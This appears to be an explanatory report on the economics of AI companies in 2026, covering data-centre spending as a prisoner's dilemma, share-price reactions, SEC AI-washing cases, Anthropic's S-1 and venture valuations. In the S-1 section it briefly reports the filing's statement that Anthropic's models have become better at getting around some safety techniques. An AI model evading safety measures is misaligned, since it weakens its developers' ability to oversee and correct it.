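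According to the Associated Press, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, were up 15% early in the day in Tokyo but finished down 7% after the report on OpenAI's revenue. The US jobs figures cannot explain the reversal, because the government published them after the Tokyo exchange had closed.

The jobs report showed that US employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of around 85,000 to 90,000. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 5.08% to 5.02%. Associated Press linked the lower yields to the jobs report, while Xinhua linked them to investors moving to safety as shares fell. One day's trading cannot separate these explanations, which is why Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 releases to draw any conclusions about yields. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day. The index ended the week 1.27 points, or about 0.02%, below its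 close on 27 November.

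## What competition and investors push AI companies to promise and spend

AI companies kept spending in the autumn of 2026 while investors worried about the returns. In October Meta raised the bottom of its forecast for 2026 capital spending (on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) from $130 billion to $135 billion and left the top at $145 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026). An executive who doubts AI profits can still have good reason to build, because the payoff depends on what rivals do.

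### Why rivals all build

Suppose two companies compete to sell AI services and will together earn profits of $200 billion over the next five years, before the cost of any new data centres. If both build data centres or neither does, they share the profits equally. If only one builds, it can offer faster and better models and takes 90%.

New data centres cost each company $100 billion. Interest at 4% a year adds $20 billion over the five years, and each company recovers $60 billion by using the buildings and chips for other work, so the net cost is $60 billion. The table shows each company's profit in billions of dollars, with company A's first.

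| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 100, 100 | 20, 120 |
| **A builds** | 120, 20 | 40, 40 |

If B holds back, A earns $100 billion by also holding back and $120 billion by building. If B builds, A earns $20 billion by holding back and $40 billion by building. A therefore earns more by building, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both build and earn $40 billion each, although each would have earned $100 billion if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies can't easily escape it by agreeing to build less, because competition law generally forbids rivals from limiting supply together.

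Building raises A's share of the profits by 40 percentage points in either case, from 50% to 90% or from 10% to 50%. Forty per cent of $200 billion is $80 billion, which is more than the net cost. In general, building is the best reply when:

net cost of building < (sole builder's share − 50%) × total profits

The result assumes that the winner takes most of the profits, that the company can reuse the capacity, and that finance is cheap. If any one of these assumptions changes enough and the others stay the same, holding back becomes the best reply.

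| Assumption | In the example | Holding back becomes the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits a sole builder takes | 90% | below 80% |
| Value recovered by reusing the capacity | $60 billion | below $40 billion |
| Interest rate | 4% | above 8% |

Executives have defended their spending with versions of these assumptions. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said on the company's results call of 23 July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He argued that if Alphabet built too much, the infrastructure would last a long time and other parts of the company could use it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, relied more on the idea that the winner takes most. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that building too slowly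 was the greater risk because it would leave a company out of position for the most important technology in history.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been more worried about building too much. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it bought computing power to match a revenue forecast and the revenue arrived a year late. Anthropic has no advertising business, so it could reuse less of any surplus computing power.

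It isn't clear that the winner takes most of the profits. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic acknowledges its success depends in large part on developing the best models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the company as relying on AI that helps to improve AI, and as expecting to lose to its rivals if that fails. But customers seem to change suppliers quickly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that Google's Neon model quietly took market share within weeks of its release in late November, and that Amazon's first open model, Ergo, was well received in its first few days. OpenAI created this market in 2022 and has not been able to keep it to itself. If an advantage lasts only a few months, a company that builds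 alone may take 90% of the profits for half a year but far less than 80% over five years.

There is better evidence that data centres can be reused. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft at least $389.9 billion for computing. All four also develop their own models, so a company that falls behind in models can rent its data centres to whoever is ahead. This works only while another company is ahead and able to pay. If overall demand for AI disappointed, every company would try to rent out spare capacity at once, and the $60 billion in the example might shrink to very little.

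Borrowing has become more expensive. The US government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years in early December 2026, and companies pay more than the government does. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that infrastructure costs have pushed some of the biggest spenders to raise more money in capital markets, while Microsoft still generated plenty of cash. A company that can pay for data centres from its own sales can keep building after one that relies on borrowing has to stop.

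The example also assumes that total profits stay at $200 billion however much the companies build. An optimist would dispute this, since more computing power makes better models, which can do more kinds of paid work. If building by both companies raised total profits above $320 billion, each would earn more than $100 billion after costs, and both would be better off than if they had held back. Judging whether AI companies are overspending therefore requires a forecast of demand. Their decision to build doesn't settle the question, because they would build whether or not total profits rose.

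A company may even want everyone to slow AI development while refusing to slow down alone. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but considers further restraint useless unless the whole industry joins in.

### Do investors reward the spending?

When a company announces a spending plan, its share price shows whether investors think the plan will pay off. The table covers three rounds of quarterly results for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, and two announcements by Oracle, with the one-day change in share price after each. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon rent out computing power through Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) respectively. Growth rates compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

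| Trading day | Company | Capital spending news | Cloud or revenue news | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Jan 2025 | Microsoft | $22.6bn in the quarter | Azure +31% | −6% |
| 30 Jan 2025 | Meta | $60–65bn planned for 2025 | Revenue +21% | +2% |
| 5 Feb 2025 | Alphabet | About $75bn planned for 2025 | Google Cloud +30% | −7% |
| 7 Feb 2025 | Amazon | About $100bn planned for 2025 | AWS +19% | −4% |
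| 10 Sep 2025 | Oracle | Yearly plan raised from $25bn to $35bn | Contracted future sales of $455bn | +36% |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Microsoft | $34.9bn in the quarter | Azure +40% | −3% |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Meta | $70–72bn for 2025, much more in 2026 | Revenue +26% | −11% |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Alphabet | 2025 plan raised from $85bn to $91–93bn | Google Cloud +34% | +2.5% |
| 31 Oct 2025 | Amazon | About $125bn for 2025 | AWS +20% | +10% |
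| 11 Dec 2025 | Oracle | Yearly plan raised from $35bn to $50bn | Revenue below forecasts | −11% |
| 29 Jan 2026 | Microsoft | $37.5bn in the quarter | Azure +39% | −10% |
| 29 Jan 2026 | Meta | $115–135bn planned for 2026 | Revenue +24% | +10% |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Alphabet | $175–185bn planned for 2026 | Google Cloud +48% | About 0% |
| 6 Feb 2026 | Amazon | About $200bn planned for 2026 | AWS +24% | −6% |

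The shares fell eight times, rose five times and barely moved once. The S&P 500 moved by about 2% or less on each of these days, so market-wide moves explain little of the larger changes. But a company publishes its spending plans in the same hour as its sales, profits and forecasts, and an event study can't separate their effects. A reader who picked three or four rows of the table could support almost any claim about spending.

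Cloud growth does not explain the pattern either. AWS was growing faster in February 2026, when Amazon's shares fell 6%, than in October 2025, when they rose 10%. Between those dates, Amazon's planned yearly spending went from $125 billion to $200 billion, when analysts had expected closer to $150 billion. Meta's shares fell 11% when it hinted at a large spending increase for 2026, then rose 10% three months later when it gave a figure for that increase and forecast strong sales. Investors seem to have reacted only to what they had not expected, as they do with other news.

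Another cause of Microsoft's 10% fall was its disclosure that about 45% of its contracted future cloud sales came from OpenAI. Oracle's record $455 billion of contracts also depended heavily on OpenAI, which had reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power over about five years. Investors who bought Oracle shares on 10 September 2025 were in effect betting on OpenAI's revenue forecast. On 4 December 2026, after the news that OpenAI was short of its sales target, Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua. By then the shares had lost more than they gained in the 36% jump.

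By October 2026 investors seemed to focus more on cash. Companies spread the cost of a data centre over its life when they calculate profit, so buying $30 billion of chips that last six years lowers yearly profit by only $5 billion, even though the full $30 billion leaves the company at once. EconoTimes' *Stocks Rise Ahead of Big Tech Results* (2026) reports third-quarter growth of 103% for Google Cloud and 48% for Azure, and says the two companies' cash flows diverged. Microsoft's cash flow was far better than analysts had expected. onvista's *Hyperscaler-Zahlen* (2026), a German report on the same evening's results, described Microsoft as shining and Alphabet as slumping. Alphabet did worse with investors even though its cloud business had doubled. This is one evening and two companies, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors simply reward growth in AI sales.

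The semiconductor index fell 6.7% on 22 October, the day after Meta reported its quarterly results and raised its capital spending forecast, even though a good part of such spending goes to chipmakers. Meta's capital spending in the quarter was $34.91 billion, or 54% of its $64.60 billion revenue. Angelo Kourkafas of the brokerage Edward Jones wrote that investors were weighing the cost of AI infrastructure against uncertainty about when it would pay off. They may have taken the higher spending as a sign that a cut would have to come later. Meta warned that returns on its AI projects would take longer than returns on its core business.

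### Why optimism pays, and what restrains it

AI companies have to persuade investors, researchers and customers of their prospects. Investors supply the money for computing power years before the sales arrive. Researchers accept part of their pay in shares, so a job offer is worth more to them if they believe the company will grow. A bank that builds its software around one company's models wants to know that the company will exist in five years. An optimistic business forecast can help make itself true, because a company that people expect to succeed finds it easier to raise money, hire and sell. A modest forecast can make all three harder, even if it is accurate.

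Selection makes the bias worse. People who expect little from AI rarely found AI companies, and among those who do, the ones with the highest forecasts make the largest bids for chips and staff. So the industry's public forecasts could be too high on average even if everyone making them were sincere.

Some executives do try to lower expectations. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but also predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. The remark did OpenAI little harm, since a shake-out might hurt its weaker rivals more.

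US securities law restricts what companies say about the present more than what they say about the future. Companies may not mislead investors about material facts, for example by claiming customers or products they don't have. But the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 largely protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided the companies present them as forecasts and attach meaningful warnings. A chief executive who predicts, with such warnings, that AI will transform every industry by 2030 therefore runs little legal risk, but would run much more by falsely claiming that the company's software already does so.

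### The cases against AI-washing

AI-washing means trying to attract investors or customers by overstating how much a company or fund uses AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, announced its first AI-washing cases in March 2024.

| Date | Target | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Delphia, an investment adviser | AI used clients' data to pick investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
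| March 2024 | Global Predictions, an investment adviser | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| June 2024 | Founder of Joonko, a hiring start-up | AI found diverse job candidates for many large clients | Invented clients and revenue; investors lost at least $21 million | Fraud charges |
| October 2024 | Rimar Capital and two executives | AI-driven trading platform | The platform did not exist as described | $310,000 in penalties |
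| January 2025 | Presto Automation, a listed restaurant technology company | AI took drive-through orders without staff | Most orders needed human help | No penalty |
| April 2025 | Founder of Nate, a shopping app | AI completed customers' purchases | Workers overseas did it by hand; investors had put in more than $42 million | Civil and criminal fraud charges |

All six cases concern claims about what a product did at the time. The SEC did not pursue anyone over a capability forecast that failed. The settled penalties in the table total $710,000, which would hardly deter a company that could raise tens of millions of dollars on the claim. Criminal charges are a stronger deterrent, but prosecutors have to show that the founder knew the claim was false. That is much easier when people in a call centre are doing the work than when an executive has made too optimistic a forecast.

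The cases also involve small companies. A large company has little need to lie about whether it uses AI, but it can exaggerate how much the AI contributes. In October 2026, Meta attributed rising advertising revenue to AI-driven recommendations. The claim may well be right, but outsiders have no simple way to check how much of the 26% increase came from AI.

### What talk about AI is worth

Companies have more reason to exaggerate about AI if investors reward them for talking about it. FactSet, a financial data company, found that more than 300 companies in the S&P 500 mentioned AI on their earnings calls for the third quarter of 2025, and that their shares had risen more that year on average than those of companies that did not. This is weak evidence that talking about AI raises share prices. Chipmakers and cloud companies talk about AI because they sell it, and their shares rose because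 their sales did. To isolate the effect of the talk, a researcher would have to compare companies with the same AI business that differ only in how often they mention it.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured each company's investment in AI from its employees' work histories rather than from what the company said about AI. Companies that hired more people with AI skills later grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly because they introduced more new products. The hiring may not have caused this growth, since successful companies can also afford more specialists, but an optimist would still do better to follow a company's hiring than its statements about AI.

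The earlier blockchain craze provides a better test of pure talk. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng, De Franco and colleagues, 2019) examines announcements that US companies filed with the SEC about blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin. It separates companies with an existing blockchain business from those that only speculated about one. Speculative announcements became more common as the price of Bitcoin rose. The companies' shares jumped after these announcements, then lost much of the gain over the next month.

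*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) examined 95 companies that changed their names to internet-style ones, typically by adding ".com", in 1998 and 1999. The companies earned cumulative abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether a company did most of its business on the internet or almost none, so investors were paying for the name. Share prices did not drift back down in the following months.

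That last finding means that a sceptic who correctly saw that a new name does not create profits, and sold these shares short in 1999, would have had no quick reward and quite possibly a ruinous loss before the crash came in 2000. Managers had learned to supply whatever name investors currently liked, and Cooper and several co-authors found in 2005 that shares in companies that dropped the ".com" after the crash also gained, by about 64% over sixty days.

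The comparison with AI is limited because most of the renamed companies were small, and small companies' shares jump easily. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the companies most exposed to generative AI outperformed those in the least exposed by only about 5%, with exposure measured by the work their employees did. Still, the name-change study shows that investors in a boom can reward a label for months, which gives a company today a reason to add "AI" to its description even if it expects the boom to end.

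### What Anthropic wrote when it was liable

A company selling shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement, and it is liable for material errors in it, even innocent ones. The legal protection for forecasts introduced in 1995 does not apply to a first sale of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing, therefore offers an unusual chance to compare what its leaders say in public with what the company writes when buyers can sue. The cover states that no regulator has vouched for the document's accuracy, so the threat of lawsuits is the main check on it.

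Anthropic's filing still opens optimistically. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it begins with the prediction, prefaced by "we believe", that abundant AI will transform every sector of the economy and have a greater effect than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet. The warnings that follow fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Part of the difference must be that lawyers now write longer risk sections, because there are 50,400 words of risk factors in the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that does not claim its technology could endanger humanity.

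The filing gives a gloomier picture of Anthropic's finances than the public talk does. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 rose 1,300% to $16.28 billion, and about 80% of it came from business customers who pay by use. Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, much of which it owes however little its customers buy, and up to $750 billion counting leases on chips. Kahn reports that customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services as of June, so the cloud commitments were about 44 times as large.

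Anthropic also told investors that it expects its revenue growth rate "to decline over time" and that it might have to cut its prices. It admitted that it had underestimated its computing needs in the past, and warned that overestimating them would leave it paying for equipment nobody used. Both errors appear in the payoff table, where a company that builds too little loses customers to its rivals and one that builds too much has to pay for the excess. Under some of the agreements, failing to meet one obligation could also put the company in default on others.

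Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, compares the filing with Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. In the filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and attributes the warning to concerns raised by people inside and outside the company. It adds that its models write much of its code and increasingly perform its safety research, that they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

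Commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic's risk disclosures were candid. Mills called the risk factors the wildest in the history of stock-market listings. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated controlling AI as a mostly routine problem, and tried to sound like a normal company. Both have a point, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz was comparing it with its own leaders.

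A risk factor is poor evidence of what a company expects. Companies list dangers so that they can later show a court they gave warning. A longer list gives more protection, so they have good reason to include remote possibilities and no reason to say how remote they are. Passages with numbers are more informative, such as the one giving the $475 billion figure, which Anthropic had to get right.

The extinction warning gives investors little reason to prefer another share, because if AI destroyed humanity, those who had avoided Anthropic would be no better off than those who had bought. Having to pay for idle computing power would hurt Anthropic's shareholders but not people who had invested elsewhere. Investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares the following month.

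### How OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

OpenAI is still private, so it publishes no accounts, and outsiders follow its business through its annualised revenue. In September 2026 several news outlets put this at about $70 billion, but on 8 October *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion.

The two figures differ because they count sales through partners differently, not because OpenAI had lost any sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to an AI model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method records $100 of revenue and $20 of expense. OpenAI's method, for certain partner sales, records $80 of revenue. Both leave $80 and comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service. Investors had asked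 OpenAI for a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so the company recalculated its revenue by Anthropic's method. The result reached the press without the explanation.

The change matters a lot to investors who value companies by their sales, but it should matter much less to those who value them by their profits, which are the same. A company worth $1 trillion is valued at about 14 times its revenue if that revenue is $70 billion, and 20 times if it is $50 billion. AI shares still fell sharply on the report, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. Investors had presumably read the $70 billion as evidence of demand, and OpenAI is one of the largest buyers of what the other AI companies sell. The next day Rao (2026), in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, described the company responding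 to the disappointing figure with a promise about future revenue.

Annualised revenue is an imprecise measure. Forlini notes that companies can calculate it by scaling up revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as a mixture of current subscriptions and a projection of customers' usage over the coming year. A fast-growing company's annualised revenue can be far higher than its sales over the past year. If monthly sales grow by 10% a month and reach $4.17 billion, annualised revenue is $50 billion, but sales over the past twelve months were only about $31 billion. The $50 billion figure is a fair guide to the next year only if customers keep buying at the latest rate.

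OpenAI was roughly 20% short of its internal target at the end of November, which implies a target of about $62 billion. To reach it, the company needed to grow 25% in December, after two months of almost no growth. The target was reasonable by the company's own standards, since sales had grown 50% between the second and third quarters and the target assumed that growth would halve.

OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly, that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, and that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly". All of this can be true while total revenue is flat, if other sales are shrinking or if the growth came before October. A private company can choose which parts of its business to describe. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and it will then have to publish its total revenue, under the same liability that led Anthropic to write that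 its customers can leave.

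## How venture capital and stock-market listings price AI companies

Until OpenAI lists its shares, their price comes from funding rounds, in which a company sells new shares to a small group of investors at a negotiated price. Most AI start-ups raise money this way. Many of these investors can make money from forecasts they expect to fail, so the resulting valuations may not show how strongly they believe in AI, though people often cite them as evidence of this.

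### How a venture fund makes money

A venture fund collects money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, and buys stakes in young private companies. It aims to sell these stakes within about ten years. The managers typically charge 2% of the fund a year and keep 20% of any profit.

Suppose investors put $100 million into such a fund. The managers charge $20 million in fees over ten years and invest $8 million in each of ten companies.

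| Outcome | Companies | Invested | Multiple | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 5 | $40m | 0 | $0 |
| Returns the money | 3 | $24m | 1 | $24m |
| Does well | 1 | $8m | 4 | $32m |
| Becomes a giant | 1 | $8m | 40 | $320m |
| Total | 10 | $80m | | $376m |

The profit is $276 million. The managers keep 20% of it, or about $55 million, and the investors get back $321 million, 3.2 times their money. If the giant had failed too, the fund would have ended with $56 million and the investors would have lost 44% of their money, though the managers would still have had their $20 million in fees.

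A more sceptical manager might spot all five failures in advance but also turn down the giant, and put $20 million into each of the other four companies, which return $140 million in total. After the manager takes a share of the profit, the investors get $132 million, a gain of 32% over ten years. The sceptic judged nine of the ten companies correctly, but the fund that backed the five failures more than tripled its investors' money.

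A fund can therefore sensibly back a company whose business forecast it thinks is probably wrong. If a founder's plan has a 5% chance of returning 40 times the money and otherwise returns nothing, an $8 million stake loses $8 million 95% of the time and gains $312 million 5% of the time, for an average gain of $8 million. The bet breaks even at a probability of 2.5%, so a fund could invest at this price even if it thought there was a 97% chance that the founder was wrong.

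Ten such bets, each with a 5% chance of success, have a 40% chance of producing at least one winner if the companies' fortunes are unrelated (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But AI companies' fortunes are closely related, because lower-than-expected demand for AI would hurt all of them. If all ten succeeded or failed together, the chance of any winner would fall to 5%, though the average gain would be the same. A fund of AI start-ups is therefore less diversified than the number of companies it holds suggests.

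This reasoning also depends on a low entry price. Investors who bought into Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 could not hope for 40 times their money, because the company would have to be worth more than $38 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. An investor who will either double their money or lose it all needs a better than even chance of success to expect a profit. Investors can therefore back a small early round while deeply doubting the company, but they have to believe much of its forecast to back a very large late one.

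Notable Capital, which mostly backs young companies, made a bet between these extremes. Faisal (2026), in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*, reports that it put roughly 10% of the US part of its fund into Anthropic in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, by far the highest in the firm's 25 years. DeepSeek had released R1 weeks earlier. At the price of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, the stake was worth roughly 15 times its cost, or about one and a half times the whole US part of the fund, so investors would have a gain even if every other company Notable backed with that money failed.

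### Why sceptics have almost no say in private prices

In a public market, a sceptic can sell a share short and push its price down. A private company controls who may own its shares, which are practically impossible to borrow, so a fund that thinks a start-up is worth a fifth of its asking price can only decline to invest.

Edward Miller argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) that when investors disagree and can't easily sell short, the most optimistic ones set the price, because the company needs only enough buyers to take the shares on offer. Suppose five funds value a start-up at $2 billion, $3 billion, $5 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion, and it sells its new shares to one of them. The fund with the highest valuation has to outbid only the second highest, so the start-up is priced between $10 billion and $20 billion, although the average valuation is $8 billion.

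If the five opinions were $6 billion, $7 billion, $8 billion, $9 billion and $10 billion, the average would still be $8 billion, but the price would be between $9 billion and $10 billion. More disagreement raises the price even when the average opinion stays the same. Investors disagree about AI companies more than about most businesses, so Miller's argument implies that private AI valuations will be too high.

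The main reply, from Diamond and Verrecchia (1987) in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, is that rational buyers know the pessimists are missing from the market and lower their bids to allow for it. In their model, a ban on short selling makes prices slower to reflect bad news but does not make them too high on average. Which account fits AI start-ups better depends on whether the winning fund considers why every other fund offered less, which it has a reason not to do if it fears missing the next giant company.

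Sceptics can also bet indirectly. Someone who doubts OpenAI's business forecast can short Oracle or SoftBank, whose shares have fallen on bad news about OpenAI. But such a bet also depends on everything else those companies do, and it puts little direct pressure on OpenAI's valuation.

### What a headline valuation measures

The valuation a company announces after a funding round, called the post-money valuation, is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. This calculation treats every share as equal, but venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which give them their money back before the holders of ordinary shares (mostly founders and employees) get anything.

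Suppose a start-up has 90 ordinary shares and sells 10 preferred shares for $100 million. Each new share costs $10 million, so the headline valuation is $1 billion. The company will later sell for either $1 billion or $100 million, with equal probability.

| | Sold for $1 billion | Sold for $100 million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 preferred shares | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| 90 ordinary shares | $900m | $0 | $450m |
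| Whole company | $1,000m | $100m | $550m |

The investor paid $100 million for a stake worth $100 million on average, so the price was fair. But the company is worth $550 million, just over half the headline figure of $1 billion, and an ordinary share is worth $5 million, half the price of a preferred share. Nobody in this example has to be optimistic, and the investor never forecast that the company was worth $1 billion.

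Gornall and Strebulaev's *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020) applied a more elaborate version of this calculation to 135 American start-ups with headline valuations above $1 billion, using the terms in the companies' legal filings. On average the headline valuation was 48% above the paper's estimate of fair value, and 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion by that estimate. Some investors had much stronger protection than the right to their money back. In 2014 the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46, for a valuation of $6 billion, and promised the buyers at least $18.56 a share if it went public. It listed at $9 a year later and had to give them extra shares to make up the difference.

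Anthropic's terms were milder. Its preferred shares carried a right to the original money back and no more, according to *Anthropic stock*, a record kept by Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. In the May 2026 round, investors paid $589.01 each for about 101 million shares, or about 6% of the company, which gave the headline valuation of $965 billion. If a buyer had later acquired the company for $500 billion, those investors could have claimed their $59 billion instead of a proportionate $31 billion, leaving everyone else about 6% worse off. This distortion is far smaller than in the worked example, where the protected investors could take everything.

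Miller's point about the keenest buyers applies more strongly to Anthropic than the point about preferred shares, because the price of 6% of the shares set the value of the other 94%. Forge's record of the same round also includes about 163 million shares at $20.93 or $50.48, which appear to come from earlier investments that converted at prices agreed long before.

### Where the money has gone

The data firm PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body, counted about $209 billion of US venture investment in 2024, of which AI companies received 46%. In 2025 the total was about $340 billion and AI's share was about 65%. Crunchbase counted about $300 billion of venture investment worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, with about 80% going to AI.

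A few companies account for most of that growth.

| Round | Amount | Headline valuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40bn | $300bn |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn |
| xAI, January 2026 | $20bn | About $230bn |

OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $217 billion in the first five months of 2026, more than all US start-ups combined raised in 2024. Much of this was not venture capital in the usual sense. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised about $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion, some of it conditionally, and the buyers in Anthropic's May round included the fund managers Fidelity and Capital Group and the chipmakers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Chipmakers and cloud companies can gain from an AI company's spending even if its shares do badly, so they may accept a higher price than an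 investor who only wants a return.

The totals are therefore a poor guide to how investors see an ordinary AI start-up. Many have done badly. Builder.ai, a British company that promised to build apps with AI, became insolvent in 2025 after raising more than $450 million. Humane raised about $230 million for a wearable AI device and sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million. Inflection raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion in June 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired most of its staff and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups, had 966 customers close in 2024, up from 769 the year before, though most of these were not AI companies.

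Failures are easier to see than falls in value, because a company that would have to accept a lower price often avoids raising money. The press then keeps quoting its last valuation for years. Forge estimates current prices from the few trades that take place, and at the end of October 2026 its estimates differed widely from the prices set in the last funding rounds.

| Company | Business | Last round, per share | Forge estimate | Difference |
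|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Data and AI software | $253.00 | $288.40 | +14% |
| Glean | AI search for companies | $49.02 | $38.90 | −21% |
| SambaNova | AI chips | $127.10 | $75.97 | −40% |
| Dataminr | AI alerts on breaking news | $44.00 | $7.50 | −83% |

These estimates may rest on very few trades, and ordinary shares should sell for less than preferred ones. But an 83% discount is too large for that to explain, and anyone relying on Dataminr's last round would value the company at $4.1 billion.

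Venture funds report paper gains long before they have any cash, usually based on the price in a company's latest funding round. A new investor who pays a high price thus improves the reported returns of every earlier investor, which helps those funds' managers raise their next fund. Carta found in 2024 that only 9% of the funds started in 2021 had returned any cash to their investors after three years, compared with 25% of those started in 2017. Many of the 2021 funds had bought at the top of the previous boom.

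Even Anthropic's listing returned almost no cash to venture funds at first. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reports that the seven co-founders sold about 3.38 million each, which accounts for all of those shares. The firm Iconiq had invested more than $6 billion and held a stake worth over $26 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, reports similarly large stakes at two other firms. All of these were paper gains, and a fund has to find buyers before it can pay its investors.

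### Anthropic's price, round by round

A stock-market listing tests private investors' optimism because it lets sceptics sell. Comparing Anthropic's private and public share prices requires adjusting for a change in the number of shares. The private price of $589.01 in May 2026 and the $965 billion valuation imply about 1.64 billion shares. The $83 offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. Anthropic issued only 1.4 billion new shares at the listing, so each old share must have been split into about ten.

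The table divides the private prices by ten and uses the main price in each round. For 4 December it uses a price of about $120, because Forlini put the shares about 45% above the offer price by then.

| Round | Date | Headline valuation | Adjusted price | Value of $1 at the $83 offer | Value of $1 on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | May 2021 | $0.6bn | $0.26 | $323 | About $470 |
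| Series B and C | 2022–23 | $4.0bn, then $4.6bn | $1.12 | $74 | About $107 |
| Series D | October 2023 | $14.6bn | $3.00 | $28 | About $40 |
| Series E | March 2025 | $61.5bn | $5.61 | $14.80 | About $21 |
| Series F | September 2025 | $183bn | $14.10 | $5.90 | About $8.50 |
| Series G | February 2026 | $380bn | $25.91 | $3.20 | About $4.60 |
| Series H | May 2026 | $965bn | $58.90 | $1.41 | About $2.00 |
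| Public offering | November 2026 | $1.5tn | $83.00 | $1.00 | About $1.45 |

Every group of investors made money, and the earliest made by far the most. The S&P 500 gained about 74% from the Series A to 4 December 2026, and about 25% from the Series E to the same date. Investors in a venture fund would have received less than the table shows, because the fund's managers take fees and a share of the profits.

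Anthropic's valuation rose about 2,400-fold between its Series A and its listing, but a Series A share rose 323-fold. The gap arose because the company kept selling new shares to pay for computing. Calculating an early investor's gain from the two valuations would therefore overstate it more than sevenfold.

The gains also depended on investors being able to hold on to their shares. Forge lists Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, among the Series B investors. FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic, some of it customers' money, and collapsed in November 2022. The officials winding up FTX sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped to repay customers. At the offer price in 2026, the same shares would have been worth about $37 billion.

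Amazon and Google made the largest dollar gains. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts their paper profit at roughly $260 billion. Both sell Anthropic computing power under very large contracts, and an investor who will get part of the money back as sales can afford to pay more for the shares. Amazon's and Google's willingness to invest is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's worth than the same offer from a pension fund.

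### The first two weeks of public trading

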